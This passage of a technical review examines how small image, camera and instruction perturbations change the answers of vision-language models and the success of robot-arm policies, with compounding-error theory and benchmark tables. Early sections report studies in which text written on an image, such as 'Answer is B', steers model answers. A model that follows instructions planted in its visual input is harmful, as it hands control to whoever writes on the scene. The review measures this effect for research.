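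The wording of text written on an image directly affects the model's answer. When the correct answer was "yes", writing *Answer "No"* on the image cut accuracy from 73% to 52%, and writing *Answer "Yes"* raised it to 81%. The same texts hardly changed accuracy on questions whose answers were A or B.

Wani and colleagues tested the effect of the text's meaning separately from the effect of its appearance. Adding an empty box to the image changed Qwen3-VL-2B's answer in 4.3% of trials, the same box with random characters changed it in 6.4%, and the box with a phrase such as "Answer is B" changed it in 19.2%. Most of the effect therefore comes from the language model's tendency to treat the text as an instruction, and only a small part from covering some of the picture. Still, when the model's original answer was right, text naming a wrong option changed the outcome in only 10.7% of trials.

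Rosenfeld and colleagues found that overlaid text changed the answer for 58% of SEED-Bench images with questions about what is written in the picture, compared with 12% to 18% in the other categories. Overlaid text is not a clean test of sensitivity on these questions, because it can change the correct answer. For a robot that reads labels or signs, the added text would be new information rather than a harmless perturbation.

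### Internal change behind an unchanged answer

A model can give the same answer to two versions of an image even though its internal state has changed. Wani and colleagues call this change representation drift. They measured it in Qwen3-VL-2B as the cosine distance between hidden states in the final layer. This distance is 0 for two vectors that point the same way and 1 for two at right angles, and it averaged 0.228 between unrelated images. Sideways shifts moved the state by 4.1% of that average, rotations by 8.8% and written instructions by 77.7%.

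There are three reasons to doubt that the model ends up treating the picture almost like an unrelated one, as the last figure suggests. First, Wani and colleagues measured the state from the words of the model's free-form answer, so an instruction that changes the words also changes the state. Second, their averages cover all the variants, including those that changed the answer. Third, the effect was much weaker in Gemma-3-4B, a model from another family, where written instructions moved the state by about 18% of the distance between unrelated images. Measuring the state before the answer begins avoids the first problem. Measured this way under a multiple-choice prompt, the states of Qwen3-VL-2B for the original and changed versions had a cosine similarity of 0.995 after a shift and 0.918 after a written instruction, where 1 would mean no change in direction.

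Small image changes alter the model's internal state, usually by much less than a different picture would. The answer stays the same if its score is far enough ahead of the next-best answer's. When the answer changes, it can get better or worse. Sideways shifts corrected nearly as many answers as they spoiled, while rotations did more net harm, turning 390 right answers wrong and 262 wrong answers right.

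Errors lean more in one direction when the question is whether an object is present. Qwen3-VL-2B answered "no" to almost every such question when it was given no image, and image changes tended to push it towards the same answer. It then reported fewer objects that weren't there but missed more that were. Rotation and rescaling mostly made the model miss objects, which would make a robot overlook a mug it was looking for.

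### One different word, then a different action

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives a small image change more chances to affect the answer. Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, tested this with physics questions from M3CoT, a set of illustrated problems that take several steps to solve. They changed the exposure of each picture by 0.45 to 0.65 EV. One EV doubles or halves the light, so a change of half an EV makes a picture about 40% brighter or 30% darker.

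At least one of the 15 exposures tried per image changed the answer for 9.6% of images with GPT-5.5, 21.7% with Claude Opus 4.8, 47.6% with Qwen3-VL-8B and 62.4% with Gemma-3-12B. Jung and colleagues call these figures flip rates, but they are the percentages of images that were vulnerable. If the answer for each affected image had flipped only once in 15 trials, the flip rate per trial would be 0.6% for GPT-5.5 and 1.4% for Claude Opus 4.8. The true rates per trial lie between these minimums and the published figures.

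This way of counting helps explain an apparent conflict with Wani and colleagues, who found in a small check on Qwen3-VL-2B that brightness and contrast changes flipped at most 1.8% of answers. They counted trials and scored the answer options directly instead of letting the model write out its reasoning.

Some of the flips in the commercial models may also not be caused by the image changes. Jung and colleagues ran the open models with settings that always pick the most probable token, and repeating one complete test produced the same 1,040 responses, so the flips in those models must come from the changed pixels. They report no repeated runs on the unchanged image for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8. A commercial model can answer the same request differently from one run to the next, and each of the 15 extra tries is another chance for that to happen.

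Some evidence suggests that the commercial flips aren't random. Of the 41 images on which GPT-5.5 flipped, 31 also made Qwen3-VL-8B flip, compared with about 20 expected by chance. But difficult questions would make both models' answers unstable, so the overlap isn't conclusive.

Jung and colleagues also tested the open models on Robo2VLM, a set of questions about scenes with robot arms. In one example, Qwen3-VL-8B received two pictures that differed only slightly in exposure. Its two answers matched word for word until one continued with "a new task" and the other with "another task". Both phrases are reasonable and mean almost the same thing. But a language model generates each word based on the ones before it, so the answers diverged further and ended with different predictions of the robot's action.

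In a second example, Gemma-3-12B was told that a robot was moving away from a can it had just released, and had to choose the robot's next action. For the original picture, it chose "approaching the can with open gripper", which matches the reference answer. For a darker version, it chose the action the robot was already carrying out. A planner that made this error would repeat a step. The question is poor, though, because going back to the can isn't the only sensible action after releasing it, and vague questions probably leave the model's scores for the options closer together.

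Image changes affected robot scenes less than the physics questions. Exposure changes affected 19.1% of the Robo2VLM images for Qwen3-VL-8B and 26.3% for Gemma-3-12B, again measured as image vulnerability. Simulated lens smudges affected 15.4% and 27.0%, respectively, and motion blur affected 16.8% and 33.0%.

### Margins at the point of divergence

To find where answers diverge, Jung and colleagues measured the difference in probability between the two most likely next tokens at every step of the written reasoning.

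The model received the same preceding text with the original image and with the changed one. In the answers that flipped, its preferred next token differed between the two images at 2,775 positions and matched at 88,071. The margin was below 0.3 at 93.0% of the positions where the preferred token differed and at 11.7% of those where it matched.

This is largely expected, because a slight change can reverse the order of two tokens only if their probabilities are close. A low margin is still a weak warning sign, because tokens on which the runs agree are so much more common that, on these figures, the runs disagreed at only about one in five low-margin steps. The margins in the run on the original image were no better at predicting which answers would flip, since the chance of a flip stayed between 48% and 60% whatever the size of the margin.

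Rosenfeld and colleagues, by contrast, found a close link between confidence and stability. Answer length may explain the difference. When a model replies with one word, it makes a single decision, which the margin describes fairly well. About 14% of the tokens in Jung and colleagues' data had low margins. At that rate, a 200-token answer would contain nearly 30 low-margin tokens, and a change to any of them could alter the reasoning that follows.

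The size of the change in a model's internal states predicts a changed answer no more clearly than the margin does. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that variants that changed the answer moved the internal states further, on average, than variants that didn't. Jung and colleagues found almost no difference in size (15.2 against 15.6 in their units) but did find a difference in direction, which they use to steer the model's hidden states back while it answers. A large shift can leave the answer unchanged, as it can with reworded prompts.

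### One correct answer or sixteen

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models, including several flagships of late 2026, the same 544 questions six times each. The repeats show how much a model's answers vary when the input doesn't change. Most people find the questions easy. An example is counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four similar ones, and 58% include an image.

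The strictest score is the probability that 16 answers drawn from a family, four for each question, are all correct. If a model answers a question correctly $c$ times in six, the chance that four of those answers picked at random are all correct is

$$\frac{\binom{c}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}},$$

and the family's score is the product of this value over its four questions. The measure is harsh, since a single wrong answer in six lowers a question's value from 1 to one third. The table gives the results in percent for five of the models.

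| Model | One try | Same question, 4 of 4 right | Whole family, 16 of 16 right | Whole family, visual questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 97.5 | 92.4 | 90.2 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 95.6 | 85.8 | 77.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 91.5 | 73.7 | 62.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 87.8 | 63.0 | 51.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | 52.6 | 18.6 | 4.1 |

Claude Opus 5.5 had a 6.4% chance of giving both right and wrong answers across four runs of the same question, and GPT-6.2 Astra had a 0.4% chance. These models are newer than the ones Jung and colleagues tested, and the questions are different, but the results show that variation between runs can account for a noticeable part of a figure like 21.7%, especially over 15 tries.

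Mistakes in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, according to an AI judge whose labels a second AI judge mostly confirmed. The most common were misjudged positions, directions or paths (31%) and wrong counts (23%). Extra reasoning did little to prevent these mistakes. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its score fell by 42.4 points on mathematical and symbolic tasks but only 3.1 points on visual ones. If the encoder's output doesn't contain the right count, the language model can't recover it by reasoning for longer.

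The gap between one try and sixteen doesn't measure only sensitivity to small changes, because the questions in a family may have different correct answers. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same question, which accounted for 78 of the 89 wrong answers. Some visual detail evidently made that question harder, but the result doesn't show whether the detail was relevant.

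Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the failure rates don't apply to everyday requests. Human raters scored 90.8% on the first question in each family, below the one-try scores of the best models. Nobody tested the raters on repeated tries or on the other three questions in each family.

### Whether larger models are steadier

Wani and colleagues compared models of different sizes within three open families on SEED-Bench and concluded that robustness does not improve with scale. The table shows their results in percent.

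| Model | Accuracy on original images | Image vulnerability | Flip rate with written instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 61.7 | 37.6 | 19.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 65.4 | 47.6 | 27.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 65.7 | 39.7 | 19.6 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | 33.0 | 19.9 | 7.6 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 55.9 | 25.5 | 8.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 47.0 | 47.1 | 20.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 53.0 | 67.1 | 31.6 |

They also tested a 32B version of Qwen3-VL, but its accuracy dropped to 44.1%. They attribute the drop to the scoring method and don't rely on the result. Hua and colleagues criticised that method, likelihood scoring, for exaggerating the sensitivity of language models, so some of the other figures may also be inflated. The smallest LLaVA model looks the most robust in the table, but its accuracy is only 33%, which suggests that the image has little influence on its answers.

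Jung and colleagues found that more accurate models changed their answers less often, and that parameter count didn't explain the ranking. Gemma-3-12B is larger than Qwen3-VL-8B but was less accurate and less stable. This doesn't contradict Wani and colleagues, who compared small open models that got at least a third of the questions wrong. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 answered more than 90% of the physics questions correctly, so they had far fewer questions on which two answers were nearly tied. Rosenfeld and colleagues' results fit the same pattern, since GPT-4o was only about three points more accurate than Qwen2.5-VL-7B on NaturalBench and was no more stable.

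Most plausibly, adding parameters to a small model doesn't reliably make its answers more stable, but a model for which the questions are easy changes its answers less often. None of these studies gives the same perturbed images to several generations of one commercial model, which would be the best test. In the nearest evidence, Kelly and colleagues found that the chance of 16 correct answers out of 16 on families of visual questions rose from 30.5% for Claude Fable 5.1 to 62.4% for Claude Fable 5.2, and from 73.9% for GPT-6 Astra to 90.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

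## How one wrong output becomes a failed task

A robot's policy works in a closed loop, because each action changes what the camera records next. Suppose a small perturbation sends the gripper two centimetres to the left of a mug. The next image shows the gripper beside the mug, or the mug lying on its side. Most policies learn by imitating recordings of people who did the task well, so their training data contain few such views. The next action is therefore more likely to be wrong too, and can take the robot even further from anything in the recordings, a process called compounding error.

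### A 1% error rate over 100 steps

Suppose a policy has a 1% chance of error at each step, independent of the other steps, and the task takes 100 steps. The chance of at least one error is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63.$$

An early error does more harm than a late one because more of the task remains. If the robot never gets back on course, a first error at step $t$ spoils that step and all later ones, $101 - t$ in total. The expected number of off-course steps is

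$$\sum_{t=1}^{100} 0.01 \cdot 0.99^{\,t-1}\,(101 - t) \approx 37.$$

If the robot instead recovered immediately after every error, the expected number would be $100 \times 0.01 = 1$.

If a robot cannot recover from an error, the expected number of off-course steps grows faster than the length of the task. At an error rate of 0.1% per step, the expected number is 4.9 in a task of 100 steps and 18.8 in one of 200. Doubling the length gives the robot twice as many chances to make an error and, on average, leaves about twice as many steps after the error to be off course.

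### The quadratic and linear bounds

Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved a general version of this result in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average chance that the policy chooses a different action from the expert in situations the expert encounters. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and $J(\pi)$ and $J(\pi^*)$ are the expected total costs of the policy and the expert over $T$ steps.

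Until its first wrong action, the robot is in the same situations as the expert. The chance that the first wrong action comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon_t$, the policy's error rate at that step on the expert's path. From then on, at most $T$ steps can go wrong, at a cost of at most 1 each. Adding up over all steps gives an extra cost of at most $\sum_t \varepsilon_t T = T^2\varepsilon$, so

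$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon.$$

In the 1% example, the bound is 100 extra off-course steps, which is no help because the task has only 100 steps. The bound is more useful at low error rates. At 0.01%, it is 1, and the expected number of off-course steps without recovery is about 0.5.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, gave conditions under which the extra cost grows only in proportion to $T$. Here $\varepsilon$ is the error rate in the situations that the policy itself gets into, including those that follow its own mistakes. A wrong action must also add at most $u$ to the total cost if the expert takes over right afterwards. The policy makes $T\varepsilon$ errors on average, each costing at most $u$, so

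$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon.$$

If an expert could correct any mistake within five steps, $u$ would be about 5, and the bound on the extra cost in the 1% example would also be about 5. If the mug has shattered, no expert can help, and $u$ can be as large as the number of steps left, which makes the bound quadratic again. Even when mistakes are reversible, the policy needs a low error rate in the situations that follow them, and it can't learn what to do there from recordings of flawless runs.

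Wu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *On the Vulnerability of LLM/VLM-Controlled Robotics*, apply the quadratic term to robots controlled by language models, but they call it the probability of a mistake during the task. With a 1% error rate and 100 steps, the term is 100, and a probability can't exceed 1. Their formula amounts to

$$\Delta_T = \delta T + (1-\delta)\,\Delta_{T-1},$$

where $\delta$ is the error rate per step. With probability $\delta$, the robot errs now and loses all $T$ remaining steps, and otherwise it faces the same risk with one step fewer. This is the expected number of off-course steps, 37 in the example. The probability of at least one mistake is $1-(1-\delta)^T$, which is never more than $\delta T$. Wu and colleagues are still right that longer tasks are more likely to contain a mistake.

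### When actions are numbers

The bounds above count how often the policy's action differs from the expert's. This suits a planner that chooses among a few possible steps. But a motor command is a real number, and a policy will almost never match the expert's command exactly. By that count it errs at almost every step, so the bounds are useless for motor commands. An analysis of motor commands has to consider how large the errors are and whether they grow.

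Control engineers call a system stable if deviations die out. In one strict definition, two runs that start in states $x_1$ and $x_1'$ and receive commands $u_k$ and $u_k'$ must satisfy

$$\lVert x_t - x_t'\rVert \le C\rho^{\,t-1}\lVert x_1 - x_1'\rVert + C\sum_{k=1}^{t-1}\rho^{\,t-1-k}\lVert u_k - u_k'\rVert,$$

with $C \ge 1$ and $\rho$ between 0 and 1. Take $C = 1$ and $\rho = 0.95$. A single displacement of 1 mm shrinks to less than 0.01 mm after 100 steps, and an error of 1 mm in every command never adds up to more than 20 mm. If deviations instead grew by 5% per step, 1 mm would become 13 cm after 100 steps.

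Imitation might seem safe in a stable system, but Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that it isn't always. They constructed problems in which the system is stable both on its own and under the expert's control. If $\epsilon_n$ is the error achievable on the expert's own path after $n$ demonstrations, the imitator's error over $H$ steps can still be at least

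$$c\,\min\!\left\{1.05^{H}\epsilon_n,\ \frac{1}{ML^2}\right\},$$

where $c$ is a constant and $L$ and $M$ limit how steeply and how abruptly the policy's output can change.

The errors grow because of the policy's own corrections. The proof uses two systems that can't be distinguished from the demonstrations. Corrections that stabilise one destabilise the other, so a policy learned from the demonstrations alone will fail on at least one. In a simulation of such a system, sending no commands caused larger errors at first, but they didn't build up, and this eventually worked better than every learned policy.

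This exponential growth is a worst case under specific assumptions. The learner doesn't know how the system responds to commands, and it can't practise or ask the expert for more help. The policy's output depends smoothly on the current state alone, and any randomness in it is the same in every state. Many VLAs don't meet these assumptions. π0, for example, predicts chunks of actions and generates them with a random process that depends on the camera images. Varied enough demonstrations also prevent the exponential growth. Rounding commands to a fixed list of tokens, as OpenVLA does, makes it possible to count errors again, but Simchowitz and colleagues point out that the rounding error can itself grow exponentially.

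### What action chunks change

A policy that predicts action chunks responds to new images less often. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that this can be an advantage. While the robot carries out a chunk, the policy can't amplify a deviation by reacting to it, and a stable system shrinks the deviation by itself. If the chunks are long enough, the total error stays within a constant factor of the error on the demonstrations, however long the task is. The required length is usually short. Predicting a chunk but carrying out only its first action doesn't give this guarantee. In a simulated tool-hanging task, carrying out slightly longer chunks greatly increased the success rate.

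The guarantee holds only if the system is stable without feedback from the policy. Robot arms typically meet this condition when the model outputs target positions for the gripper and a fast low-level controller moves the arm to them. For systems that aren't stable, Zhang and colleagues instead add noise to the expert's movements during some of the demonstrations, so that the data include examples of the expert getting back on course.

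The theory also assumes the policy receives the exact state of the system instead of camera images, so it covers imperfect learning but not a perturbed camera. When the camera is perturbed, predicting actions in chunks of ten means that a 100-action task needs only ten predictions, so the policy has fewer chances to make a wrong one. But a wrong prediction from one blurred frame determines ten actions before the policy can use a new image to correct the error.

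### Perturbed inputs in two older systems

Wu and colleagues tested how often small input changes cause task failures in two systems, VIMA and Instruct2Act. VIMA, a model trained on robot tasks, outputs target positions for a predefined controller. Instruct2Act uses a general language model, GPT-4-Turbo in these tests, to write a program that calls the robot's functions. VIMA dates from 2023 and GPT-4-Turbo is several generations old, so the failure rates are a poor guide to current systems.

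They describe four kinds of mismatch that can turn a changed input into a failure:

- **Text and image:** the model doesn't connect a phrase such as "crimson block" with the red block in the picture.
- **Text and action:** the model misreads "place inside" because it learned the task as "put into".
- **Perception and physical world:** an object appears in a different place from where it is.
- **Language model and action:** the plan doesn't fit the software that executes it, for example because the program contains a wrong variable name.

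The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over four simulated tasks from the published results.

| Perturbation | VIMA | Instruct2Act |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.4 | 27.8 |
| Synonyms for objects | 64.0 | 11.3 |
| Synonyms for attributes such as colour | 65.0 | 13.4 |
| Unrelated object added to the scene | 71.0 | 21.5 |
| Instruction reordered | 70.4 | 16.3 |
| Instruction padded with detail | 64.7 | 10.0 |
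| Image slightly transformed, so objects appear to move | 31.5 | 11.9 |
| Image quality lowered | 79.3 | 10.4 |

Wu and colleagues report that success rates fell by an average of 22.2 percentage points for VIMA and 14.6 for Instruct2Act across text–image, text–action and perception perturbations. Instruct2Act was more fragile despite its smaller drop, because it lost about half of its successes while VIMA lost about a quarter.

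VIMA performed well with poor images but not with transformed ones. It outputs a target position, so an apparent shift in the image can immediately send the gripper to the wrong place, without errors compounding. The number of steps also seems to matter. When synonyms replaced object names, VIMA's success fell from 98.7% to 66.7% on a simple manipulation task, but from 48.0% to 8.7% on a task where it had to pick up objects in order and put them back. The longer task was already much harder without synonyms, so its length may not be the only cause.

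Some of the rewordings were not small. One changed "red swirl block" to "vibrant, crimson block adorned with mesmerizing swirling patterns". Oddly, Instruct2Act without perturbation completed the task of picking up and restoring objects in only 3.4% of runs in the easiest setting, but in 54.2% in the hardest, which had unfamiliar objects. Wu and colleagues credit the language model's planning ability for this, but the same model did the planning in both settings.

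### Errors added directly to the actions

Guo and colleagues also tested the effect of wrong outputs by adding noise to a VLA's commands after the model had computed them. Without noise, π0 completed 96.0% of LIBERO episodes. With noise at 2.5% of each command's range, it completed 52.4%, and at 5% it completed none.

They then compared 17 perturbations of four kinds, each at a fixed strength. The table shows success rates in percent.

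| What the perturbation affects | π0, average | π0, lowest to highest | OpenVLA, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions (5 types) | 44.5 | 23.0–63.5 | 17.7 |
| Camera images (6 types) | 62.6 | 20.8–93.7 | 29.7 |
| Environment (3 types) | 74.8 | 37.1–94.3 | 50.6 |
| Instruction (3 types) | 80.9 | 78.7–84.7 | 55.4 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that actions are the most fragile part, but the ranking depends on the perturbation strengths they chose. Noise equal to 5% of a pixel's range is barely visible, while noise equal to 5% of a command's range pushes the arm off its path at every step. Replacing a word with a synonym can't be measured as a percentage at all. The differences within a category are also larger than those between categories. π0 succeeded in 93.7% of episodes with motion blur but only 20.8% when a tenth of the pixels were dead, which is lower than under any action noise. In the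 environment category, the low score comes from pushing the arm with a force of 200 newtons, while extra objects and changed lighting hardly mattered.

Adding 0.03 to every command, on a scale from −1 to 1, reduced success to 23.0%, while random noise of up to 0.04 in either direction left it at 63.5%. LIBERO commands are small displacements of the gripper, so a constant offset adds up while random errors partly cancel. Over 100 uncorrected steps, the offset would total 3 units, compared with a typical total of about 0.23 for the random noise.

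Replacing 5% of the command values with extreme ones also did less harm than the constant offset, leaving a success rate of 52.7%. Each command has seven values, so about 30% of the commands contained at least one extreme value. π0 evidently corrected many large errors when the commands around them were sound.

Guo and colleagues attribute the fragility of actions to errors that accumulate quadratically, but they didn't measure how the errors grow. Action noise hurt π0 more on LIBERO's Long tasks, which is consistent with compounding errors, but those tasks are also harder in other ways. One of the published noise strengths is probably wrong, because the paper reports 31.4% success under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, although π0 failed completely at a noise level of 0.1 in another test.

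### When feedback corrects an error

Errors can grow in a closed loop, but the policy can also correct them because the next image shows the result of the mistake. In the 1% example, suppose an off-course robot has a chance $r$ of getting back on course at each step. The expected number of off-course steps out of 100 falls from 37 at $r = 0$ to 14 at $r = 5\%$ and 4.6 at $r = 20\%$. The chance of at least one error is still 63%, but most errors now have little effect.

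Few experiments measure whether a robot can recover from a failure midway through a task. *CARE* (2026) notes that most robot benchmarks start from fixed initial states and offer little support for testing such recovery. The most detailed figures come from *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (Yu and Qiu, 2026), which tested four policies on a cheap, imprecise robot arm for 320 episodes. It counted a recovery when the robot returned to a valid state after a failure and continued the task without help.

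| Policy | Success rate | Recoveries | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 56.3% | 8 of 26 | 30.8% |
| Wall-X | 51.3% | 8 of 39 | 20.5% |
| ACT | 33.8% | 2 of 31 | 6.5% |
| SmolVLA | 32.5% | 1 of 31 | 3.2% |

The counts are too small to show whether π0.5 or Wall-X recovered more often, but both clearly recovered more often than SmolVLA. Recovery also depended on the task. The four policies together recovered 11 times in 62 opportunities when packing snacks into a box, but only once in 39 when sorting blocks by colour. Yu and Qiu define an opportunity as any failure event, but for several tasks they list fewer opportunities than failed episodes. They must have applied a narrower standard, so the true recovery rates may be lower.

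Feedback helps only if the policy responds to it. Each of the four policies repeated movements without making progress in more than 90% of its failed episodes. In 46% of π0.5's failed episodes and 98% of ACT's, the policy also carried on as if a failed step had worked, for example by moving an empty gripper to the box. Guo and colleagues saw similar behaviour on a real arm and attribute it to training data that seldom include recoveries. In one of their tasks, increasing the number of demonstrations from 25 to 100 raised π0's success rate under perturbation from 37.5% to 65.0%. Without perturbation, π0 succeeded every time with either number of demonstrations.

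Systems that replan can recover too. In *VLCP* (2026), a VLM writes a short block of control code, receives new images and writes the next block. Of 75 episodes, 55 contained a failed grasp, and in 15 of those (27.3%) the robot later picked up the object, typically three replans after the miss. A version that never received new images couldn't recover, and its success rate fell to nearly zero. *Continuous Conditioning of VLAs with Augmenting EMG and Visual Task Descriptors* (2026) added muscle signals and visual task descriptions to a VLA. The original model never recovered from a failed grasp, but the versions built for each of three participants sometimes did.

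A single flipped output is harmless if the new action works as well as the old one, such as when the gripper passes a bowl on the left instead of the right. It is also usually harmless if the robot is still moving through free space, the next image shows the deviation, and the policy can correct it in the time left. But a flip that opens the gripper while it is holding an object over the floor can end the task.

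How long the perturbation lasts also matters. A flickering lamp may spoil one image, but the policy can use the next one to correct its course. A moved camera or a reworded instruction lasts the whole episode, so the policy may make the same error at every step, much like the constant offset that hurt π0 more than occasional extreme commands did. If a reworded instruction makes the robot choose the wrong mug, even perfect feedback will only help it pick up that mug. The 1% example doesn't describe such cases because its errors are independent.

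## Robot arms when the camera, lighting or objects shift

LIBERO-Plus is the most common test of how robot arms cope with moved cameras, new lighting and rearranged objects. Fei and colleagues released it in October 2025 and presented it at the CVPR conference in 2026. They generated 14,000 variants of the 40 standard LIBERO tasks and tested ten policies on them without further training. The variants change the camera, the arm's starting pose, the lighting, the background, the image quality, the layout of objects or the wording of the instruction.

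### Which of the changes are small

The table gives the ends of the ranges that Fei and colleagues published for the perturbations they measured in numbers.

| What changes | Mildest | Strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Camera's distance from the scene | 1.01 times the original | 2 times the original |
| Camera's position on a sphere around the scene | within 15° | within 75° |
| Direction the camera points | 2° | 10° |
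| Arm's starting joint angles | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Gaussian blur (standard deviation) | 1 pixel | 10 pixels |
| Motion blur (radius) | 5 pixels | 35 pixels |
| Zoom blur (enlargement) | up to 11% | up to 56% |

Lighting variants change the light's colour and direction, the brightness of highlights and whether objects cast shadows. Background variants use 950 textures for the walls, table and floor. Layout variants either add objects from a pool of 416 or move and turn the target.

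A bump could plausibly move a camera 1% farther away or turn it by 2°. Doubling the distance roughly halves the apparent size of every object, and moving the camera 75° around the scene gives a view almost from the side. Fei and colleagues call their perturbations "modest", which fits only the mild end of these ranges.

The joint-angle figures describe the total change across the arm's seven joints, presumably in radians. If a change of 0.5 were spread evenly, each joint would turn by about 11°. If the gripper is half a metre from the base, turning the base joint alone by 11° moves the gripper more than 9 cm. The strong variants therefore test whether a policy can plan a new path.

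### Results for the 2025 policies

The table shows success rates in percent for six of the policies. OpenVLA-OFT appears twice, because Fei and colleagues also trained a version without its wrist camera.

| Policy | Clean | Camera | Starting pose | Lighting | Background | Image quality | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 |
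| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 75.8 | 70.3 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 |
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 31.6 |

Changes to the camera and the starting pose did the most harm on average. New backgrounds and lighting did much less harm, except to the weaker policies.

The two lowest figures for π0 may be due more to one test run than to the model. *ΔWAM* (2026) lists a rerun in which π0 succeeded in 61.0% of the camera variants and 40.8% of the starting-pose variants, but doesn't explain why these results differ from the earlier ones. The rerun is more plausible, at least for the camera, because its result is close to that of π0-FAST, a variant that differs mainly in how it encodes actions.

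Each figure also pools mild and strong changes, so a user can't infer from any of them what a slight bump would do. The benchmark's five difficulty levels don't separate mild changes from strong ones, because they rank a variant by how many of four reference policies solved it, not by how much it changes the scene.

Fei and colleagues removed variants that all or most policies had solved, leaving 10,030 in the released benchmark. Most scores on this version are within a few points of those in the table. Later papers quote results from the released version, on which π0 scores 13.8% when the camera changes and 6.0% when the starting pose changes.

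### The second camera

LIBERO-Plus moves only the camera that watches the scene from outside, so a policy with a second camera on the robot's wrist still gets one view from the usual angle. Without the wrist camera, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate under camera changes fell from 59.7% to 16.8%. Its success rate was also lower under lighting changes and poor image quality, but slightly higher when the starting pose changed.

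Policies almost always failed when Fei and colleagues blacked out both camera views, but three of them still completed 43.0%, 43.6% and 67.3% of their episodes when only the outside view was black. The wrist camera shows the gripper and the nearby object up close, so its view depends little on the rest of the room. Fei and colleagues conclude that the wrist view also explains why lighting changes did so little harm. OpenVLA-OFT's results support this, since lighting changes lowered its success rate by 11 points with the wrist camera and by 27 points without it.

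The camera column thus partly measures whether a policy can fall back on an undisturbed camera. That is realistic for a two-camera robot when someone bumps one camera, but too optimistic for a robot with a single camera. A wrist camera also doesn't guarantee success. Fast-WAM, a 2026 policy that uses both views, succeeded in only 16.4% of the camera variants.

### Do policies remember where objects were?

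Fei and colleagues also scored the two kinds of layout variant separately. For five policies, including π0 and UniVLA, adding objects lowered success only slightly, but moving the target lowered it a lot. They infer that the policies had memorised the target's position rather than learning to find the object.

The result for extra objects is weak evidence about whether the policies attend to the right object. Fei and colleagues read it as a sign that they do, but a policy that always reaches for the same spot would ignore clutter just as well, unless something blocked its path. Moving the target is a better way to distinguish between these two explanations.

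A policy can fail on a moved target for reasons other than having memorised the original position. It may see the object but never have learned the movement needed to reach it, or it may reach the object but fail to grasp it. Some new placements may also be harder for any policy. LIBERO-Plus keeps variants that none of its four reference policies solved, and a success rate doesn't show whether a failure occurred because the variant was impossible or because the policy had memorised a position.

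Some of these failures are hard to explain by a lack of motor skill. When the LIBERO-PRO team replaced the target with a different object, the arm still reached for the replacement. In Ide and colleagues' test, X-VLA mostly failed on moved targets that a reference model could handle. Yet *ΔWAM* reports that X-VLA scores 89.7% on LIBERO-Plus when the arm starts in a different pose. This is the pattern one would expect of a policy that steers towards a remembered location.

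*StellaVLA* (2026) describes a policy that receives a structured demonstration of the task along with its instruction. It scored 23.5 points higher than a similar policy under camera changes and 14.7 points higher under changed starting poses, but only 0.1 point higher under changed layouts. The paper attributes this last result to the positions in the demonstration no longer matching the scene.

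Memorisation can't fully explain these results, though. These policies failed when the images went black, but an arm that simply replayed a stored movement would be unaffected by black images or a moved camera. More likely, many policies learn which movement goes with which familiar picture. Moving the camera breaks that link by changing the picture but not the correct movement, while moving the target breaks it by changing both.

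Nor do all policies have this weakness to the same degree. π0.5 coped with most of the placements that defeated X-VLA.

A training experiment suggests that the camera weakness comes largely from missing data. Fei and colleagues replayed LIBERO's recorded movements in scenes with new cameras, lighting and textures, and kept the runs that succeeded. After training on more than 20,000 of these episodes, a version of OpenVLA-OFT improved its success rate under camera changes from 55.6% to 92.8%. Under changes to the starting pose, which the new data didn't include, its success rate rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. But the training cameras differed from the test cameras by just 5°, so the policy had seen something close to every test view.

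### Two perturbations at once

In a real room, the camera, lamp and tablecloth may all differ from those in the training data, so Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT with every pair of six perturbations, 2,000 times per pair.

Among the successful episodes, let $q_{11}$ be the share with both perturbations $i$ and $j$, and let $q_{10}$ and $q_{01}$ be the shares with only $i$ or only $j$. Fei and colleagues measure the interaction by a "compositionality gap", the covariance of the two perturbations among these successes:

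$$\Delta_{ij} = q_{11} - (q_{10}+q_{11})(q_{01}+q_{11}).$$

To calculate it, write $s_{00}$ for the success rate with neither perturbation, $s_{10}$ and $s_{01}$ for the rates with one of them, and $s_{11}$ for the rate with both. Dividing each rate by their sum gives the shares, and the formula simplifies to

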